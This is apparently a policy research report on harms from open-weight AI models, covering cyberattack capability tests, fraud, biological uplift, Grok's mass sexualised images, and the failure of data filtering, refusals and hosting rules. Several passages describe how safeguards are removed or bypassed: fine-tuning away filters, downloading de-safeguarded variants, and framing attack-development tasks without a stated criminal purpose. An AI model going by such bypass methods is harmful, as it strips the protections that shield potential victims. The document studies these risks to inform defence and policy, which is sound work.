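| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber capability | 6–7 months |

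These estimates agree well for such different tests, and they are close to the three to six months by which open language models trail closed ones in general ability. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. Epoch's figure is at the top of AISI's more recent range, but the tests differ too much to show that the gap has widened again.

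Even a short lag behind closed models can mean a large gap in ability, because closed models improved so quickly in the spring of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

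Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberately built route in, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In the same assessment, Kimi K3 tried to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, which the strongest models managed for 20 flaws on average. If K3 had a 7% chance with each flaw, it would still fail all 41 times about once in twenty such tests:

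$$(1 - 0.07)^{41} \approx 0.05$$

So K3's chance of success was probably below 7% under those conditions.

By October an open model had done better on a related task. Firefox's source code is public, so people can sometimes read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the user, and it did so for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would have to act before the update shipped but would not have to discover a flaw. A closed model might do this better, but that hardly matters for this kind of attack.

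Open models can also make attacks cheaper to repeat. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. The difference is much smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Refusals did little to prevent misuse of GLM-5.2. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without a stated criminal purpose. Security staff do the same work to test their own systems, so it is hard to tell from the task alone who is asking. People with a model's weights can also remove its refusals altogether. CAISI therefore treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

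AISI forecasts that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. That seems reasonable given the measured lag, although AISI said it was uncertain whether the lag would change. Developers can also influence the outcome, as Moonshot tried to do by removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

### Fraud, manipulation and abusive text

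For fraud, the evidence of harm is much stronger than the evidence about which models caused it. The safety report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes deepfakes as increasingly common in fraud and scams. That finding covers open and closed tools together, and because deepfakes are pictures, video or voices, it is weak evidence about language models of either kind.

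Senators Blumenthal and Hawley compared two language models in 2023, but their example of the fake son's message tested only whether each model would comply with a single request. It did not show whether the message would fool a parent or whether criminals were using LLaMA this way. The phishing pages in the 2026 espionage campaign are a documented use, but those attackers had both DeepSeek and Claude Code.

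Measuring manipulation is even harder. A fake product review or political comment may look the same whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote it, and most readers never find out that it was fake. A researcher who traces a group of fake accounts still has to connect the text to a model and determine whether it changed anyone's mind. A forecast that cheaply generated text will flood politics with propaganda could be right about the volume but overestimate the effect, since people may ignore most of it.

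Abusive text includes threats, harassment and sexual writing about real people or children. Unlike code or a scam, a threat can hurt someone as soon as they read it. Victims can report abusive text, but they usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. At least some of the documented abuse involved a closed model, ChatGPT, as the senators acknowledged, and the American hotline's totals do not separate open models from closed ones. Anybody can write a cruel message without help, so AI matters more when someone wants to send thousands of personal messages or keep up conversations with many victims at once.

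### Help with biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and expert judgement rather than attacks. Language models can produce laboratory instructions, help with failed experiments and answer technical questions, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the safety report. The experts remained very uncertain how much this raises the risk, because making such a weapon involves practical barriers that instructions do not remove.

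Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the report's highlights, which barnoldlaw (2026) reprinted. The safeguards were a precaution. A test can fail to rule out such help simply because it is too weak to settle the question, so the companies' decision does not prove that the models can help, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

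When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, the model answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

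Open and closed models may differ more in their willingness to answer than in their knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored the open model GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, the same models scored 39.3%, 70.5% and 48.4%. However, GPQA is multiple choice, and the high GPQA scores leave little room for differences to show. Answering exam questions is also very different from guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

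Some alarming figures about "open biological AI" concern specialised scientific tools rather than chat models. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, states that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools is both risky and open. Adding these tools to the case against downloadable chat models would count a different risk.

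### Why text leaves fewer traces than pictures

A fake sexual picture can itself be the harm. It can humiliate the person shown as soon as somebody shares it, and she can report it. IWF analysts can count a criminal file even if they never learn who made it or with which model.

Text usually has to lead to another act before it hurts anyone. Malicious code has to run on a victim's computer, a scam has to persuade someone to pay, and instructions for a weapon do no harm until somebody follows them. Each step gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example when a bank stops a payment or an updated program blocks an attack. But the extra steps also make the harm harder to trace to a model. A hospital that loses its files to ransomware knows it was attacked, but it can't tell from the locked files whether the attacker used Kimi, Claude or no AI.

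Image abuse also leaves evidence before anyone generates a picture. Hawkins and colleagues could count model variants made to depict real people because uploaders openly tagged and named them. A hacker doesn't need a separate adapter for each target, since one general model can serve for every attack, and downloading Qwen to commit a crime looks the same as downloading it to do homework.

Companies that run closed models can inspect their customers' requests, and according to the highlights of the safety report, much of the new evidence of AI in cyberattacks comes from these companies' own security analyses. Misuse of closed models is therefore more likely to be recorded. A person who runs an open model at home creates no log that a company can search. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, and that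 even lawful use was often hard to track.

### Small harm or unseen harm

The thin record could mean that open language models have done little harm so far. When researchers saw attackers' own files, the AI had often achieved less than the headlines suggested. The Rhysida affiliate scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The successful break-ins came from leaked passwords and one unpatched flaw in a program called Metabase. In the INC and Gentlemen operation, reused passwords helped the attackers most, and one gave them access to a victim's servers, backups and security systems. These cases are good evidence because they include failures, which attackers have no reason to advertise and victims may never notice.

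The record could also be thin because most misuse goes unseen. All five cases in the table came to light through the attackers' own files, chats or mistakes. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unit 42 saw the DeepSeek campaign only because the hacker made one careless error. Careful attackers are less likely to leave a server open, and they are probably also better at using AI. If so, the known cases understate both how often people misuse open models and how well that misuse works.

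The two explanations also differ about rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models contribute to 1,000 scams a year that cost $10,000 each, and also create a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion. The expected yearly losses are

$$1000 \times \$10{,}000 = \$10 \text{ million} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times \$10 \text{ billion} = \$100 \text{ million}$$

The rare attack accounts for most of the expected harm. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events can outweigh all the ordinary ones. Yet there is a 96% chance that four years pass without such an attack. If its yearly chance were 50%, four years would pass without one only 6% of the time. The years since LLaMA leaked are therefore decent evidence against frequent disasters but almost no evidence against rare ones.

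The evidence on cyberattacks up to late 2026 favors the view that harm has been small, at least from attacks that models run by themselves. The models' tested abilities are improving fast enough that this could change within a year, and GLM-5.3's Firefox result is the best reason to expect that it will. The absence of attacks with biological weapons is very weak evidence that the risk is low, because even a serious risk could produce no attacks for decades. Abusive pictures are far better documented than misuse of open language models, but this is partly because pictures are easier to find and count, so the difference is not enough to conclude that open image generators are more dangerous.

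## Separating the harm that openness adds from the harm closed systems also do

Even a perfect record of abuse would not show what people would have done without open models. Someone who made a sexual picture with Stable Diffusion might otherwise have used Photoshop, a closed chatbot or an older download, or might have given up. The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two totals of harm:

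$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with release}} - H_{\text{without release}}$$

Researchers can try to count the harm done after a developer releases a model openly, but they have to estimate the harm that would have been done if the developer had kept it closed.

### Six steps applied to two kinds of misuse

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing the harm that openness adds, based on threat modelling from computer security. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that already exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily people could build new defences, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

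They worked through two examples, sexual pictures of real people and the automated search for security flaws in software.

| Step | NCII from an open image generator | Flaw-finding with an open language model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures | Lone hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers |
| Existing risk | Photoshop and face-swapping; a Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised pictures of women by 2020 | Free tools already automate part of the search, and an attacker needs only one flaw |
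| Existing defences | Platforms can remove known pictures, but the software runs on home computers | Layers of security; rewards for people who report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | Anyone can use a model that somebody else has fine-tuned on a particular person; several real cases | No known successful use by criminals |
| New defences | Nobody can recall the models; sites can remove variants made for abuse | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them |
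| Assumptions | People will keep misusing released models, partly through private channels | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will invest in them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk for NCII and little for flaw-finding, though they called both analyses preliminary. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six might be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

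Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Their conclusion about NCII is more convincing because it went against their employers' interests, but their conclusion about hacking deserves a little more suspicion.

The hacking conclusion was also narrow, covering the search for flaws but excluding malware as needing its own analysis. The fourth row would look different today, because a hacker has since directed DeepSeek to search for vulnerable systems and GLM-5.3 has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The Firefox result also weakens the assumption in the last row, because an attacker who can exploit a flaw before users receive the published fix doesn't need a better model than the defenders have. Low added harm is still a fair description of the recorded attacks, which mostly succeeded through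 stolen passwords and known flaws.

Later evidence has mostly supported the conclusion about NCII. People have made thousands of model variants to depict real women, and a single open video model was used to make most of the fake sexual videos that researchers examined on 4chan. But the conclusion also depends on how much abuse closed models would allow. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that developers of closed image generators can enforce limits that users of open ones easily get around. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe without checking their defences, and events at the end of 2025 supported that warning.

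### The pictures Grok made in nine days

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into his social network X. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok gained the ability to edit photographs. Grok's first image feature, in August 2024, used another company's model, but xAI switched to its own that December. In July 2025, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited photo. Just before Christmas 2025, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

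Users could also ask Grok's public account to alter a photo, and the account posted the result publicly in the same thread. Many asked it to undress women and children. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

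The journalists estimated how many images were sexual by running two AI models over 525,000 of them. One model picked out images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. A third group, AI Forensics, published its findings in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

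| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December–8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, from 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |

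According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised and took the total output to be about 4.6 million:

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

The random sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Scaling up from those gives about 23,000, but with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

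The definitions affect these totals far more than the sampling does. CCDH counted swimwear, and neither CCDH nor the New York Times checked whether the person in the picture had consented. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that adult performers were asking Grok to undress their own photos to attract attention. So neither total is a count of NCII, though the real number was clearly very large. Indicator also gave one researcher's figure as 6,700 suggestive images in 24 hours, while the Canadian report cites news reports of over 6,000 an hour. The hourly figure is much more plausible, because the New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour.

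MrDeepFakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos, had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. A bikini picture is usually less harmful than an explicit video, but these pictures often appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and colleagues could see them.

The surge is also unusually good evidence of marginal harm. Open image generators and undressing apps were available before and after 31 December, yet Grok's output rose fourteenfold. Most of the new users evidently took up something free and easy that others on the site were already doing, and had not been waiting for a better model to download.

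### How xAI and the regulators responded

X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had started its crisis procedure on 28 December. But the companies did not limit image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, or block requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people, until 8 January. xAI said it extended the block to Grok's app and website on 14 January. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that people could still make sexual content in private on the app and website.

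The restrictions had an effect. By mid-January, the share of images sampled by AI Forensics that showed people in minimal clothing had dropped from over half to about 10%. X claimed in March that violations had fallen by roughly half, but the Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what the starting total was. In June, an investigation found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

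A developer of open weights could not have reduced the flow at all, so the episode is evidence for the value of central control. It also shows that such control does little good when a company is slow to use it. xAI's own privacy assessment had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. Its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Shortly before the surge, Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation, according to a CNN report cited by Indicator.

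In June 2026 the Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose no reasonable person would consider appropriate. The companies replied that users were responsible for what they generated. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The companies committed to four of the commissioner's five recommendations but refused to suspend Grok Imagine, and the commissioner left the case unresolved.

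Other investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not reached even a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk.

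Grok was an extreme case among closed systems. Casper and colleagues found no clear example of DALL-E 2 producing particularly offensive pictures in 2022. But Indicator reported that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make sexualised images without consent. The harm that openness adds therefore depends on which closed system it is compared with. An open image generator adds a lot of harm relative to DALL-E 2, but relative to Grok in the first week of January, it mainly adds privacy, more explicit pictures and freedom from later restrictions.

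### What undressing services run on

Many people who make NCII upload a photo to a website or app that returns a nude version, rather than using a chatbot or a downloaded model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* summarises an audit of 20 such websites, which found that customers needed almost no technical skill and could also have the person shown in sexual positions. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025) describes research by Kaylee Williams of Columbia University on apps that often need only one photo of the victim's face.

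The nudify business is more organised than the number of websites suggests. According to ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a smaller number of connected operators run many of the sites. Many sites display the logos of ordinary payment companies to look trustworthy, but route payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Most nudify bots on Telegram accept Telegram Stars, a credit that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

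These apps look like closed services to customers, but their operators probably use open weights. The most direct evidence comes from the research company Graphika, which linked the apps' growth to the release of open image models that developers could use for free (Fortune, 2023). USENIX, a computing association, describes sites that advertise inpainting, in which the model redraws a chosen part of a photo and leaves the rest alone. Open image generators can do this, and the operator needs no variant trained on the victim because her face and surroundings are already in the photo.

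This evidence is only suggestive, because Graphika's finding dates from 2023, the sites' technical claims are advertising, and outsiders cannot inspect the model on an operator's server. Still, an operator who depended on OpenAI or Google could lose access at any time, so open weights are the obvious choice.

If that is right, counting undressing services as closed systems is misleading, because it suggests that the abuse happens without open models when the operators are using them. Grok is better evidence of what closed systems do on their own, since xAI developed its own model.

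Some free websites also let people use open models without installing anything. *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds* (Vaswani, 2026) describes how AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing pages on Hugging Face. Seven readily complied with a simple request to undress a woman, although the site's policies forbid such content.

### If no new open image model appeared

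Suppose every developer stopped publishing image models tomorrow. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and their variants would remain on millions of computers, so much of the abuse that people would have committed with the next model would continue with an older one, or move to a closed service. Let $A$ be the abuse committed with the new model, $d$ the share that would move elsewhere, and $q$ the fraction by which that displaced abuse would do less harm, for instance because the pictures look less real. The new model then adds

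$$\Delta H = A\,[(1 - d) + d\,q]$$

Suppose that, without the new model, 90% of the people who abuse it would move to another tool and do a tenth less harm there. The new model then accounts for 19% of the abuse committed with it. If only half would move, the figure is 55%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the answer depends mostly on $d$, the share who would move.

For still pictures, $d$ is probably high. Hawkins and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face more than two years after its release, compared with 1.1 million for the newer and much better FLUX.1 dev. Not all of those downloads represent people, but many users evidently find the old model good enough. The operators of undressing sites could keep running the weights they have, and people who used Grok never needed open weights.

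Deepfake variants grew faster after FLUX came out, which is evidence that $d$ is below 100%, since better models seem to attract new abuse. However, old adapters don't work with FLUX, so some of the growth came from uploaders making new files for people they had already targeted.

These patterns suggest that well over half of still-image abuse would continue without any new open model. This is a judgement based on how people use existing tools, and direct measurement could change it. When a new model can do something older ones can't, much less of the abuse involving it would have happened anyway. Offenders could not have used old image weights to get the same results as the first good open video models, and the number of AI abuse videos the IWF found rose steeply within a year of those models appearing.

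### When earlier releases set the baseline

The obvious reply is that small increments add up. Suppose each of ten releases increases abuse by 10% over the level before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, yet abuse ends up at

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times its original level. The later models look nearly harmless partly because the earlier ones raised the level of abuse used for comparison. The weights that make $d$ so high today are in circulation because somebody released them.

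The six-step framework can separate the harm that openness adds if the analyst chooses the baseline carefully. In the second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues described a world without any open models, so their conclusion about NCII covers all the releases together. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model would naturally compare it with the world as it is, and would get a much smaller estimate of added harm. Both estimates can be correct. The larger one is useful for judging whether open release has done harm since 2022, and the smaller one for predicting what a ban on new models would achieve now.

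Sexual deepfakes existed before Stable Diffusion. The Telegram bot with its 100,000 pictures suggests that Casper and colleagues overstated how much harder the earlier methods were to use. Their argument about timing is more convincing. They accepted that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, "but not this soon". If a release brings abuse forward by a year, it adds a year of victims, even if another developer would eventually have published the same thing.

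A single developer that withholds its model may gain less time than that, because a competitor may publish a similar one within months. But every developer can make this excuse, and it is true only as long as the others keep publishing. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not solve this kind of coordination problem. The framework also leaves out the benefits of a release, so even a considerable marginal risk does not settle whether a developer should publish.

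Old weights are a much poorer substitute for new ones in hacking than in making fake nudes. A model released in 2022 can still make a fake nude, but an attacker with only the 2023 LLaMA weights could not do what GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Without the next open model, attackers would have to turn to closed ones, whose developers can watch for them and close their accounts. A new open language model can therefore add more to the risk of cyberattacks than another still-image generator adds to NCII, even though the harm recorded so far is much smaller.

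## Checking which limits still work after the weights are public

A developer that has published its weights cannot later restrict the model the way xAI restricted Grok in January 2026. It can choose the training data and tune the model before release, but after release control passes to the sites that host models, the firms that process those sites' payments, and governments.

### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 2

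In November 2022, three months after the first Stable Diffusion, Stability AI released version 2 with sexual pictures removed from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual content, so developers had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

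Stability AI filtered the training pictures with a LAION classifier that scores how likely each one is to be unsafe, from 0 to 1. The model card on Microsoft Azure gives the cut-off as 0.1, which is very strict because it also discards many pictures that the classifier rated as probably harmless. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had dramatically reduced the number of people in the data. Generated pictures of buildings and landscapes improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

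Many users were angry. Creative Bloq quoted one who complained that the company had "nerfed the model" and another who thought the choice should belong to the end user. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. The protests were about nudity and also about version 2's new text encoder, which responded less well to the names of artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) reported that this change had nothing to do with filtering. Stability AI loosened the filter in version 2.1, which came out on 7 December.

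The filter probably prevented little abuse. Researchers later found that the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit pictures. Mostaque told critics that they could add such content back through fine-tuning, and that adding something to a model is much easier than taking it out. Nobody had to switch to version 2, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of downloads a month two years later.

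### Why harmless pictures can combine into harmful ones

Image generators can combine things they have only seen separately. A model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no such picture was in its training data. For the same reason, removing every known abuse picture from the training data does not stop a model from generating CSAM. A model trained on both family photos of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

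To prevent a model from combining what it learns from images of children and adult sexual content into child sexual abuse material, a developer has to remove one of the two from the training data, although both are common and mostly legal. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested removing images of children in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, since "sexually explicit" is harder to define. Child-safety groups recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

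The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best one found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, and it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that did not. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, a detector this good would miss about

$$2 \times 10^9 \times 0.07 \times 0.06 \approx 8 \text{ million}$$

They then trained small image generators with and without the filter. Legal and ethical reasons kept them from testing for abuse images, so they measured how easily each model could draw a child wearing glasses, which also requires combining two concepts. Filtering made this harder, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older, but getting such a picture still took only a few more attempts.

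They describe a defence as adequate against a particular kind of user if

$$t_1 + t_2 Q \ge t_{\max}$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ the time per attempt, $Q$ the number of attempts before success is likely, and $t_{\max}$ a period long enough to put off a determined offender, such as 20 years. Outsiders usually cannot alter a closed model, so its developer has to make $Q$ very large, and can also close the accounts of people who keep trying. With open weights, anybody can alter the model and so reduce $Q$. The defence then works only if altering the model takes about as much effort as training a new one.

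None of the filtered models came close to that. Further training could restore what the filter had removed, even in a test that simulated perfect filtering by using a cartoon character that did not exist when the model was trained. The researchers concluded that filtering children out of the training data gives closed models limited protection and open models none.

The evidence is strong on whether a removed concept can come back but weaker on how hard it would be to produce real CSAM, which may be harder to generate than a child in glasses. Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds and made mothers look older. Stability AI's users had noticed a similar loss when the nudity filter removed ordinary pictures of people.

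### Removing dangerous knowledge from language models

Filtering has worked better for some kinds of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A classifier decided whether to keep each document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped all of these documents, about 8% of the main training data.

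The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered model on tests of the dangerous topics and just as well on unrelated tests. Most of this gap remained even after the researchers trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add to a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

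The researchers did not present this as a complete defence. Ten thousand steps is not a lot for someone with the equipment and skill. They suspect that the real obstacle is finding good material to train on, since even the fairly harmless stand-in they used cost more than $200,000 to put together. A filtered model could also use dangerous information that somebody gave it in a prompt, though a person who can find that information needs the model less. The models were also small, each trained with about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the usual formula, so a much more capable model might behave differently.

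O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, such as scientific facts found in only a few documents, but not on general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. This would explain the contrast with images, since making a fake nude takes no rare facts and the images a model needs to learn from are common on the web. It also suggests that filtering will do little to prevent threats and harassment, which any model that has learned ordinary language can write.

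Hacking seems to lie somewhere in between. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the news, adds that the company cut the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks.

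Moonshot measured the effect by having the models exploit real software flaws. The table gives Moonshot's results as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Exploiting a flaw depends heavily on ordinary programming, so a good programmer can work out a lot without ever having read a hacking manual. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming skill, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

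Whether the effort was worthwhile depends on what open models could already do, because Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend their abilities in cyberattacks. By its own figures, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released one does not, so the cuts plausibly reduced the marginal risk even though the model remains dangerous. But these results are for the model as released and don't show how much of the difference would remain after further training.

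### Limits added to the finished model

Developers can also teach a finished model to refuse certain requests. This helps against people who use the model unmodified, but it is the easiest limit to remove. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Most users can download a version that someone else has already modified.

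A more thorough method, called circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that it made up for one weakness of filtering training data, because the model did badly on dangerous questions even when the answer was in the prompt. No combination of defences they tried withstood every combination of attacks. The equivalent limits on image generators are weaker still, because users can switch off a filter like Stable Diffusion's.

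### What the hosting sites prohibited and what they hosted

A variant does less damage on one person's computer than on a site where thousands of people can find it by searching for an actress's name. Hosting sites cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they can make it much harder for others to find the variant. Hawkins and colleagues compared the rules of the two main sites with what they found there in December 2024.

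| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule on real people | No content without the explicit consent of the people shown | No real people in "any mature or suggestive context" |
| Did it cover the model itself? | Yes | Not clearly; it applied to pictures displayed on the site |
| What the researchers found | Almost 200 deepfake models in their sample, none mentioning consent | Tens of thousands of models tagged "Celebrity" |
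| Apparent enforcement | Mostly after complaints | Active against CSAM, weak on deepfakes of adults |

Civitai's rule had a large gap, because an uploader could share a model of a real woman that could make pornography as long as the sample pictures on its page showed her clothed. One model's description stated that its creator had trained it on sexual pictures and that its output tended to be sexual. Civitai had also let users post "bounties", which rewarded whoever made the best model of a requested subject. At least one was for a private person with hardly any public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*.

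The site did far better at keeping out models built to generate CSAM, and reported removing five to ten of them a month. This suggests a host can keep a category of model off its public pages when it tries.

Hugging Face had the stricter rule and much less of this material in 2024, but it did not enforce the rule consistently. In July 2025, after the newsletter Transformer sent it a list of links, it removed some of the models and left others up. It also had not banned the most prolific uploaders, as Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

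The site also runs models for visitors, on pages called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the most popular Spaces and set up some of its own to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation.

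Those percentages describe monitored image tools, not Hugging Face as a whole, which hosted 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026 (AI Forensics, 2026, full report). Staff cannot check that many pages by hand. But a Space runs in a visitor's browser through the site, so Hugging Face could screen requests there much as OpenAI does, and having open weights does not excuse it from doing so.

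Hosts find it harder to decide which language models to remove. An image generator file with a woman's name on it has an obvious purpose, but a novelist, a security tester and a criminal may all want a language model that never refuses. Hugging Face removed one language model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but thousands of others without safeguards stayed up. Deleting them all would remove many legitimate tools, and people could make more models without safeguards from the original weights.

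### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

Civitai changed its policy when it was about to lose its income. It banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on pictures of real people, and made those pictures harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 customers could no longer pay by card for memberships or the site's virtual currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

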